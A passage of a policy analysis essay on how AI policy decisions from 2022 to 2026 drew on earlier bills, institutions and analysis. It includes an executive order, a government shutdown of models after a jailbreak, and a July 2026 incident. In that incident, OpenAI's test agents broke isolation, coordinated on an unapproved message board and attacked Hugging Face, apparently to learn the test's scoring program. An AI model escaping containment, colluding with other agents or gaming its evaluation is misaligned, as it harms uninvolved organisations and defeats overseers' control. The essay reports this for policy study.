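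The institutions had seen the gap in rules on general-purpose systems before ChatGPT's release, but had not agreed how to fill it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was pressing for such rules in 2021. That November, a draft from the Council, which represents member states, largely exempted general-purpose systems. A later draft brought them back in. When the Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, it left most of the detail for the Commission to decide later.

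In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its own version of the AI Act, which included duties for developers of foundation models. In November France, Germany and Italy objected that these duties would hurt European companies, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December after overnight talks. It gave developers of all general-purpose models basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation. Developers of models that pose *systemic risk* must also test them, reduce the risks they find, secure them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

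This is the best-documented case of the period because the successive drafts were published. The bill was based on earlier text, but almost everything in it about general-purpose models was written after the original proposal, and the two-tier system was added in the last months of the negotiations.

Having a bill already under way probably saved a lot of time. The Act entered into force in August 2024, a little over 39 months after it was proposed. If the Commission had proposed it the day ChatGPT came out and the process had moved at the same pace, it would have entered into force in about March 2026. A separate bill on general-purpose models might have passed faster because it would have been shorter, or it might have failed without the rest of the Act. Negotiators also left much of the practical detail to a code of practice, which experts finished in July 2025, three weeks before the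 duties began to apply.

This case gives some support to both approaches. Supporters of advance planning would point out that the EU could act because it had a bill in progress. But the bill's central idea fitted ChatGPT badly, and the people who rewrote the bill needed time, technical advice and a clear understanding of what had changed.

### DeepSeek and the TikTok precedent

The alarm over DeepSeek's R1 model was much shorter. The company released R1 on 20 January 2025, and on 27 January Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion as investors wondered whether powerful AI needed so many expensive chips. Analysts quickly published conflicting views. On 29 January Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that R1 made controls on chip exports more important, while others took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. Writers also disputed how much DeepSeek had spent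 and how many restricted chips it owned.

The first government decisions had little to do with any of this. They concerned data and official devices:

- *Italy.* On 30 January the data protection authority blocked DeepSeek from processing Italians' data. It had taken similar action against ChatGPT in 2023.
- *Texas.* On 31 January the governor added DeepSeek to a list of prohibited apps on state devices, which had begun with TikTok.
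- *Australia.* On 4 February the government banned DeepSeek's products from its systems, under the same security framework it had used against TikTok in April 2023.

By 7 February, two members of the US House of Representatives had introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Congress had passed a No TikTok on Government Devices Act in December 2022 as part of a large spending law. The new bill clearly copied that law's title and method, giving the president's budget office 60 days to write rules for removing the app, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The DeepSeek bill did not pass on its own, but, as with TikTok, a related measure passed within a larger bill. The annual defence bill of December 2025 required the Defense Department to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

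It is less clear that the copied measure suited the problem. A device ban stops officials from sending secrets to a server in China. But anyone could download R1 and run it on their own computers, and Microsoft was offering it on its American cloud service by 29 January. The ban also didn't address the reason for the alarm, which was that a Chinese company had nearly caught up. Officials applied to DeepSeek's app the measure they already had for Chinese apps, a pattern Cohen and colleagues would have recognised.

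The decision closest to the analysts' debate came in April, when the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier limits, and according to press reports in January, officials had been considering a restriction since the Biden administration. R1 may have strengthened the case for a restriction, but the idea and the legal power to impose it both predated R1. A congressional committee published a critical report on DeepSeek on 16 April, too late to influence the decision, which Nvidia had disclosed the day before. The government's own evaluation of DeepSeek came in September, after the government had reversed its decision on the H20 in July.

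This record is discouraging for a rapid-response team. There was plenty of analysis, some of it good, but no early decision clearly used it. Private advice may have stopped worse ideas, such as a senator's 29 January bill to cut off nearly all AI cooperation with China, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### A failed bill in California

California's Senate Bill 1047 shows what can happen to a policy plan after it fails to become law. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 with help from campaign groups, including an arm of the Center for AI Safety. It would have applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, hire outside auditors and report incidents within 72 hours. The state could have sued a developer that failed to take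 reasonable care and caused a catastrophe.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a rule based on a model's size and cost could give the public false confidence, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then asked experts, including computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise on what the state should do.

In January 2025 Wiener introduced Senate Bill 53 without waiting for the experts' report. The bill soon included two of the least disputed parts of the old one, protection for whistleblowers and a public computing service called CalCompute. The experts published their final report on 17 June, recommending that companies disclose more about their safety practices, report incidents and allow outside checks. In July Wiener added transparency and incident reporting requirements, which he said followed the report's recommendations. Newsom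 signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Safety plan | Required | Required, and must be public |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Required | Dropped |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | Included | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
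| Whistleblowers and CalCompute | Included | Included |

A comparison of the two bills shows what the new law drew from the vetoed one, and the law's findings refer to the expert group. The group's report gave Newsom a reason to accept a law that his veto had seemed to rule out. The law still depends on a model's size, which he had criticised, though it replaces the training-cost test with a test of the company's revenue. The dropped provisions, which the industry had fought hardest, therefore probably mattered more to him than the threshold.

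No AI disaster prompted SB 53. Its supporters could start from SB 1047, which the legislature had already debated for months. They knew who objected to each part and could remove the provisions that had drawn the most opposition. The process Kingdon calls "softening up" took about nineteen months, counting from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53.

The number 10²⁶ lasted even longer. It appeared in Alstott's testimony and Biden's order in 2023, in both Californian bills, and finally in a state law that took effect after Trump had revoked the order. This repetition is weak evidence of influence, since a round power of ten is an obvious choice. But by 2024 American drafters already had that number in front of them and would have needed to justify changing it.

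### Where the decisions came from

| Decision | What it rested on | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023: Britain funds its taskforce | Earlier text (the March plan) | Documented trace |
| July 2023: voluntary commitments in the US | Earlier text for standards, otherwise unclear | Documented trace for the NIST framework, unknown for the rest |
| October 2023: US reports on large training runs | Prior institution (the Defense Production Act) and later analysis (RAND) | Documented trace for the Act; advocate's claim for RAND |
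| October 2023: US reports on foreign cloud customers | Earlier text and prior institution (the 2021 order and its emergency powers) | Documented trace |
| November 2023: Britain's AI Safety Institute | Prior institution (the taskforce), perhaps earlier text | Documented trace for the taskforce; resemblance only for think tanks |
| December 2023: EU rules for general-purpose models | Earlier text (the 2021 bill), heavily rewritten | Documented trace |
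| January 2025: Italy blocks DeepSeek | Prior institution (data protection authority) | Documented trace |
| February 2025: Australia's device ban | Prior institution (security framework) | Documented trace |
| April 2025: US licences for the H20 chip | Prior institution (export controls) | Documented trace; effect of DeepSeek analysis unknown |
| September 2025: SB 53 | Earlier text (SB 1047) and later analysis (expert report) | Documented trace |

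Seven of the ten decisions used something that existed, or that Congress had ordered, before ChatGPT or DeepSeek caused alarm. For five of the seven, this was a legal power or an agency. None has a documented link to a plan that an outside think tank had finished before the event. RAND comes closest, but its known proposals took shape mostly in the months between GPT-4's release and the order.

The table probably overstates the role of prior institutions, though. Legal powers are easier to trace than memos, because an executive order has to cite its legal authority, while an official doesn't have to cite the memo that persuaded her. The table also covers only ten prominent decisions. A list of every AI bill introduced after ChatGPT's release would contain far more text that nobody adopted.

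### Was the window too small?

Leicht argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (December 2024) that the window after ChatGPT had been too small for the policies advocates pursued. SB 1047 had failed, Biden's executive order on AI was in danger, and the EU's AI Act had used up a lot of goodwill. Advocates had raised awareness, but he doubted that they had made a comprehensive safety law by about 2028 much more likely.

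Leicht blamed the timing. Rules for dangers that have not appeared yet impose burdens immediately and bring benefits later, if at all. Warnings that don't come true also make officials doubt later ones, and he thought this had already happened with AI and biological weapons. Meanwhile, advocates had gained unpopular allies and faced organised opponents. Leicht would have preferred them to use the window to build and protect the AI safety institutes, which had met little resistance and could advise governments when the risks became clearer. He accepted that his argument would be less persuasive if dangerous AI arrived suddenly, without smaller disasters first.

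His fear about the order soon came true. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it was issued. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) claimed that agencies had finished more than a hundred actions on schedule in the order's first year, but this is the administration's own count and doesn't measure how much the actions helped. How much was lost depends on the kind of task, because a published guideline remains available after a president revokes the order behind it, but a duty to report training runs ends. Several of the order's tasks came back in 2026, and a later administration could manage them more easily because they had been done before.

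The American institute fared worse than Leicht's preference for institutions would suggest. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reported that Kelly left within weeks of the revocation and that the institute's future was unclear. The institute survived, but it was renamed CAISI and its mission gave more weight to competition and national security. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, according to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026). This was the same maximum senators had announced for setting it up, and a conservative think tank still considered it underfunded compared with its foreign equivalents.

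Britain's institute, by contrast, kept its role when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024. Britain had created it without a binding AI law, as Leicht recommends, whereas the American institute was tied to Biden's contested order. This fits his argument, but two cases are too few to confirm it. The outcomes may also differ because Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order, while Labour had made no similar promise about Sunak's institute.

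SB 53 is the main evidence against his prediction that the opponents of SB 1047 would regroup quickly and be more effective the next time. They did organise. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which would have covered SB 53, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. California still enacted SB 53 within a year of the SB 1047 veto, with the support of Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about the earlier bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

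In Leicht's defense, SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do, and nobody had passed the comprehensive law he was writing about. But he counts the money, goodwill and credibility lost in the failed push and leaves out the text it produced. Wiener could drop the audits and the shutdown duty because he already had a written bill to work from, and the objections to that bill helped him decide what to drop. A team that loses in one window should keep its draft and a record of who objected to which clause and why.

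## Claude Mythos and the US executive order of June 2026

White House officials revived a rejected draft much faster in 2026. President Trump called off the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, then signed nearly the same text on 2 June. The order was his government's main planned response to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws without human help. Somebody leaked the rejected draft, so anyone can compare it with the final version, but it is harder to find out where the officials got their ideas.

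### Eight weeks

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April but did not release it to the public. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave it to 12 American technology and finance firms so they could patch their software before hackers had a similar tool. Anthropic then extended access to about 40 software companies, in consultation with US security agencies.

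Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles did not usually deal with AI, but according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), she took his concern seriously and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier that year in a dispute over military uses of its models.

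By early May officials were considering an executive order and had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their plans. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes options that included a formal government review of new models, though some officials wanted only first access, with no power to block a release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went further, telling Fox Business that companies might release future models only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to the advocacy group Encode. The FDA approves medicines in the United States.

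The draft that officials reportedly showed to companies on 19 May was much weaker, because it made the whole process voluntary. A day later, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the draft would also postpone deciding what to do if a model's review was unfavorable.

The White House had invited the heads of five companies to a ceremony on 21 May but cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a call that morning from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks had reportedly told the drafters that he could accept the order, but warned Trump that a voluntary review might become a licensing system. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

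Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then revived the order. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, senior officials met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks on the phone, and Trump approved the order that night. Aides finished the wording the next morning, and Trump signed it as Executive Order 14409 later that day.

With eight weeks between Anthropic's announcement and the order, an outside team could have started from nothing and still finished a proposal in time.

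### Ninety days become thirty

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the leaked draft in full. The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, follows it almost word for word. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, lists two notable differences. The draft let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The signed order cut this to 30 days and added the commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted.

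Most of the other changes are editorial. For example, the draft numbered two clauses in a row "(ii)", and the final version corrects the second to "(iii)". Both versions contain the same disclaimer that the order does not authorise any mandatory licensing, so the drafters had already tried to rule out the danger Sacks objected to.

The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public might get the model later. WIRED instead counts the 30 days back from public release, and describes the earlier 90 days as a requirement, although the leaked draft made them voluntary.

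Companies' complaints about delay seem to have caused the cut. Some in the industry had pushed for 14 days, and WIRED's sources say Trump agreed once he felt that enough companies would accept 30. Nobody has explained why officials chose that number. A shorter period did have a practical advantage. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three months in which developers released six models. At that rate, the government would be reviewing about six models at once with a 90-day review, and about two with a 30-day review.

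### Where the provisions came from

Most of the order concerns the government's own computers. The Office of the National Cyber Director was already working on a policy framework for AI security in February, two months before Mythos, according to Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026). The same office reportedly led much of the drafting of the order (Horizon Launchpad, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*). Officials may therefore have reused work from February, but the overlap in staff and subject does not show that the order contains any text from that work.

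The order also relies on existing powers and programmes. It tells the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to issue binding directives to other agencies, expands a hiring scheme and asks prosecutors to enforce laws against hacking and fraud.

Early access to models predates the order. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the body now called CAISI in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Frazier and Rozenshtein think the order would have extended this arrangement, mainly by adding coordination between agencies.

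The text only partly supports that reading. It never mentions CAISI or the agreements. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA in charge, and gives CAISI's parent body, NIST, a consulting role. Companies had evidently accepted the idea of early access, but officials gave the job to different agencies.

Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that certain tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's Executive Order 14110, but does not identify them. Early access is probably one, since Biden's order required developers to report the results of safety tests, although Trump's order only invites them to take part. The drafters of Trump's order open by boasting of removing constraints imposed by the previous administration, so they had little reason to acknowledge anything they took from Biden's order.

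The *clearinghouse* has the least obvious origin. It is meant to bring companies and agencies together to find software flaws and distribute patches. Frazier and Rozenshtein wonder why the Treasury runs it and suggest that Bessent's influence may be the reason. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for it in the 2027 budget. That is consistent with the clearinghouse being a late addition, though departments also sometimes fail to budget for older ideas.

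| Part of the order | What it rested on | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting government systems | Prior institution (agencies and their powers), perhaps earlier text (the February framework) | Documented trace for the institutions; resemblance only for the framework |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Unknown | Unknown |
| Classified NSA test of hacking ability | Unknown | Unknown |
| Voluntary early access | Perhaps a prior institution (testing agreements) and earlier text (Biden's order) | Resemblance only |
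| Limit of 30 days | Negotiation with companies | Unnamed officials' accounts; origin of the number unknown |
| Prosecuting AI-enabled hacking | Prior institution (criminal laws) | Documented trace: the order cites the laws |

### The "kick the tires" proposal

The best-known outside proposal came from Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, first asked whether the president could force companies to submit their models for review. They examined three laws, including the Defense Production Act, and concluded that none was a secure basis for doing so. They then described a voluntary process that would need no new law:

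1. A developer gives CAISI its model two or three weeks before general release.
2. If CAISI finds that the model would expose important systems to attack, it tells CISA.
3. CISA's director decides whether a significant incident is likely to occur imminently, as the law requires before the agency can use certain extra powers.
4. If so, CISA can pay for help from an existing fund, for example to find weaknesses in a local government's network.

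They expected developers to agree because a company that skipped the tests would be blamed for any attack that followed, and the government might then make testing compulsory.

The article appeared on 5 May, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos and four weeks before Trump signed the order. It opens with press reports of the White House's plan, so it counts as rapid-response analysis. Ball, Frazier and Rozenshtein discussed it three days later on a podcast episode labelled "Rapid Response".

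| | Ball and Frazier, 5 May | Leaked draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do developers have to take part? | No | No | No |
| Government's time with the model | Two or three weeks before general release | Up to 90 days before other trusted partners get it | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it |
| Who leads | CAISI | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Tests | Publicly disclosed | Classified | Classified |
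| Help for others | CISA's response fund | Clearinghouse and wider access to security tools | Clearinghouse and wider access to security tools |

Frazier later described the draft order as similar to his and Ball's proposal, but he did not claim that the drafters had used it. The main similarity, voluntary early access, is the least distinctive part of the proposal. Officials were already considering first access before the article appeared, according to a press report that Ball and Frazier quote. If the president could not compel companies to give access, a government lawyer could easily have thought of making it voluntary without reading the article. Horizon Launchpad reports that Wiles pushed for the voluntary version.

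The order omits the more distinctive details. Officials did not put CAISI in charge or mention the response fund, and they chose secret tests. The cut to 30 days brought the order closer to Ball and Frazier's two or three weeks, but companies were pushing for a shorter period anyway. Ball's old job gave him a plausible route to the drafters, as Matheny's had given RAND in 2023. An email or an official's recollection could still show that Ball used that route.

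In July, *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) endorsed voluntary reviews through CAISI as the right starting point. This suggests that Ball and Frazier's article remained useful to other analysts after the order, though that is not the same as uptake.

Other outside advice is easier to judge because the order clearly left it out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) called for AI companies to pass an evaluation before they could get federal contracts, and for mandatory reports on certain risks under the Defense Production Act. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the right urged Trump to require testing, but the order he signed required nothing of developers.

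### Did personal access settle it?

Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that AI policy in this White House depends on whoever spoke to the president last. The order's history supports their argument. Sacks stopped it with a phone call, and a few senior aides brought it back after a weekend's work. A team with an excellent memo but no access to any of these people would probably have changed nothing that week.

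But Sacks affected the timing more than the content. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thinks Sacks may have won the delay but lost the larger fight, because Trump signed practically the same document. Hassett also had excellent access, but his comparison with drug approval had no visible effect on the order. Access seems to have determined when Trump signed and helped shorten the review, while nearly everything else came from the existing draft.

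An argument's influence is also hard to separate from the access of the people making it. According to WIRED, executives at several large AI firms told officials that the White House could not put off an order forever because models would keep getting more powerful. The argument was sensible, and officials listened to it because it came from those executives.

The evidence for phone calls comes mostly from unnamed officials, who have their own reasons to blame or credit colleagues. Gizmodo reported that Sacks raised his concerns with Trump on Wednesday night, while Frazier and Rozenshtein put the call on Thursday morning. Elon Musk, whom some reports named as another opponent, denied stopping the order. Reporters are also more likely to hear about a quarrel between famous people than about a staff member using a think tank's memo, so press accounts probably understate the role of research.

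An outside team might have had more influence on the drafters than on the president. According to Horizon Launchpad, the cyber director's office has only a few dozen staff, and some who worked on AI have recently left. A team that knew the people who left would have had a way to influence the draft in May, but might need new contacts for the next one.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

The government made its next big decision in about a day. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public with safeguards against hacking. Anthropic said US officials and the UK AI Security Institute had helped test those safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said the government knew about the release and did not object.

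Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about another matter, and they told him to contact Bessent. At least five other companies also called the administration.

At 1pm the next day, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down. Anthropic objected. In a letter that arrived at 5:21pm, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, barred foreign nationals anywhere from using either model without government approval. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that evening.

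This happened ten days after Trump signed an order that said it did not impose mandatory licensing. The voluntary framework was not due until 1 August, and the order did not say what officials should do about a model they considered dangerous. In May, Mitchell's sources had warned of this gap.

The shutdown relied partly on existing export controls, but officials were applying them in a new way. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", because the powers it cited were never designed for AI systems that the public can use online.

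The government seems to have based its decision on Amazon's report. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic identified a report it believed was the basis for the letter and argued that the jailbreak revealed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, agreed that the response was out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously and could have avoided the shutdown by fixing the model or pausing access.

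It is unclear whether officials checked the report before they acted. A US official later told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became apparent that the issue needed attention (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026), but those tests could have come before or after the letter.

There may also have been an earlier plan. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Its officials had grown uneasy as Anthropic gave more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. If the report is right, it fits Cohen and colleagues' theory fairly well, because the NSA had a solution ready and Amazon supplied a problem. But unnamed sources' accounts of what the NSA wanted are weak evidence of a written plan. The short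 deadline suggests improvisation, though officials can also follow an existing plan in a hurry. The entry for earlier text should therefore be "unknown".

Outside analysts had almost no chance to influence the shutdown. Even a memo written in two days would have come too late, and cybersecurity experts sent their open letter of protest after the decision. Outside analysts had more time to influence the next decision, because the government did not let Anthropic restore the models until 1 July, 19 days after the letter. During those weeks, Anthropic's engineers worked in Washington with government specialists. According to the US official, CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate and prompted further fixes. Officials therefore used technical analysis from people who already worked for the government and could test the model.

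A contingency plan that set out how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts would have helped on 11 June. A week later, Politico reported that Anthropic and the government were working on such a framework. The first step in such a plan could be to give the same code to other companies' public models and see whether they find the same flaws. That check would have tested Anthropic's main defence before anyone wrote a letter.

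## The Hugging Face attack and later AI alarms, July to December 2026

Ten days after the government let Anthropic restore Fable 5 and Mythos, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack. About 1,200 of them were supposed to work in isolation, but they traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

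Several of the AI measures American officials took over the next five months originated before the attack, although much of what they did looks like a response to it. One law that could be mistaken for a response took effect on paper before the attack.

### Finding out what happened

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. Leicht worries that attribution will take too long. In this case it took a week from the end of the attack, even though OpenAI had the agents' records.

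On 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended, OpenAI published a technical report. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, published their own reports the same day. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers. If so, a developer that only locked the answers away would leave its agents with their main reason to break out.

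It is harder to show that anybody used the reports. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) covered a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training, announced on 18 August. That was eight days before the reports came out, so the pause can't have been based on the published findings, though OpenAI presumably knew much of what was in its own report. In September Lehane listed further changes, including stronger isolation for research systems, more monitoring of models that use tools during training and tests, and clearer rules on when staff should raise concerns. These changes fit what went wrong in July, but his post doesn't mention Hugging Face or any of the three reports, and it gives other reasons for urgency, such as the abilities of OpenAI's new model, Astra.

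One of his proposals fits the attack so closely that the attack probably shaped it. He wants companies to promptly notify the victim in writing when a model, during development or testing, gets past another organisation's security without permission and reaches protected systems or confidential information. Few people would have thought to write that rule before an AI model attacked an uninvolved organisation during a test. But this is a company's proposal, and it is not known whether the August reports influenced the official decisions made that autumn.

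The reports arrived while officials were still paying attention. In the cost model, windows stay open for ten days on average, so a 44-day investigation would have about a 1 per cent chance of finishing before the window closed. But the White House was still announcing AI measures in October. New incidents helped keep the window open. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 cases that four AI developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party.

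If the cost model's other assumptions stay the same, a memo that takes twelve days scores higher than the one-year-old plan once windows average more than about 15 days. At an average of 60 days, the memo scores 0.061 and the plan 0.033. The 2023 window was also long, so ten days may be a poor guess for the length of AI windows, or at least for alarms sustained by a series of events.

### The checklist memo in use

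The writer of the checklist memo says some people reported that planning processes inspired by the memo were very helpful in responding to the attack. The writer is an advocate for the checklist and does not name them, and people who tried it and got nothing from it had less reason to get in touch.

The claim also concerns how groups organised their own work. A list of phone calls to make might save an advocate two days even if officials ignored every call. A group could raise the claim's grade by publishing its dated checklist alongside a record of what it did in July. Confirmation from an official who received something useful would raise it further.

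The writer considers the July response smaller than the crisis the memo was meant for. One reader thought the big moment had already come, because OpenAI had stopped training, while another was waiting for something on the scale of the 1929 crash or Sputnik. Anyone holding a plan in reserve has to decide whether the moment has come, and a trigger written down beforehand makes that easier.

### State laws with older roots

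The governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315, a law on frontier AI safety, on 6 July 2026, five days before the agents attacked and ten days before the attack became public. A reader who knew only the month might mistake the law for a response to the attack. Lehane lists it with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the state laws OpenAI has supported. States were already passing such laws before the attack, so some of what came later would probably have happened without it.

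California's two bills on AI auditing are a less obvious case because the legislature had passed them by 9 September, soon after the attack. Both date from February 2025, almost seventeen months before it. SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency.

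Californian legislators can replace a bill's whole text and keep its number, so an introduction date alone proves little. But SB 813 and AB 1405 kept their original subjects. The first version of SB 813 already had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and offered certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. The first version of AB 1405 was already about enrolling AI auditors.

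Both bills therefore count as text written before the attack. The attack's effect on their chances is unknown. It may have won over a few wavering legislators, but voting records don't include their reasons. The clearest change was in OpenAI's position, which Lehane attributes to the jump in capabilities. An event can evidently help a finished bill without changing its text, by moving a powerful company from silence to support.

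Lehane prefers federal assessment rules to SB 813, because assessors will need access to highly sensitive information and one set of standards would be more consistent. He backs the state bill as a substitute until Congress acts. If enough states adopt similar rules, he expects Congress to turn them into national law, which he calls "reverse federalism". A team with a draft law could use the same route and propose it to any of the fifty state legislatures, rather than only to Congress.

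### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). STL.News (2026) reports that Trump called the commitments "morally binding" but that the Accord lacks the enforcement structure of a law.

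People had been proposing outside audits of AI developers for years. The 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required them, and both Californian bills assume that somebody will carry them out. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to accepting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. The Accord's drafters could have taken the idea from any of these sources, so their use of the word "auditor" is almost no evidence of which one they used.

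The combination of all three measures is more distinctive, and it closely resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Act made managers of listed companies report on their internal controls, had outside auditors check them, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the auditor. The Securities and Exchange Commission enforces the Act. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chaired the commission during Trump's first term, and Gulf News quotes him on the discussions at the White House that day.

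That route is plausible, but the grade is still "resemblance only". Every executive of a listed company knows these rules, so several people in the room could have suggested them. If the drafters did borrow from financial law, officials were again using a familiar tool, as they did when they treated DeepSeek's app like TikTok. The tool may fit less well here, because financial auditors check accounts against detailed standards that took decades to write, and AI auditors have few such standards. California's AB 1405 could supply some of them for the national agreement, although the agreement doesn't mention the bill.

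### A task force with 120 days

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a Pentagon technology official and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, who had helped revive the June order on AI and cybersecurity. STL.News, citing Reuters, says the Force has 120 days to study AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. If the period began with the announcement, the recommendations are due on 1 February 2027, 200 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

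The Force's remit includes existing channels for reporting AI breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better with the powers it already has. The Hugging Face attack may have prompted this part of the remit, but so may a dozen later incidents. Nobody has said who proposed the Force or why. All four leaders already held government posts, and the announcement gave the Force no regulatory powers of its own.

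The Force is an unusually good opening for outside researchers because the commitment has been made but its content is still open, as in the two-stage version of Kingdon's theory. Four months is long enough to write a proposal from scratch, and somebody with a finished design for an incident hotline, one of the "orphaned" policies mentioned earlier, could submit it in the first week. Trump told the Force to deal with public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies. But Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", so the Force may be unreceptive to a proposal that slows American developers.

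The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order Trump signed on the day of the Accord, requires agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", so anyone submitting an old document will have to edit it. The legal definition is the same for now, although the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new one. CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change also makes copied text harder to trace. A program that looks for ten identical words in a row will miss a borrowed clause if "AI" has become "SI" every few words, unless researchers set it to treat the two as the same.

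### The October guidance

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) appeared on 16 October, 51 days after the three investigations. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. For example, developers should give agents only the access they need, have a quick way to stop them, and check that containment works before letting them resume.

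Most of the document's methods are old. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля*, calls it a checklist of existing practices with nothing fundamentally new. The three agencies largely agree, stating that they built on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its guide to handling computer security incidents. They also tie the practices to numbered controls in the framework.

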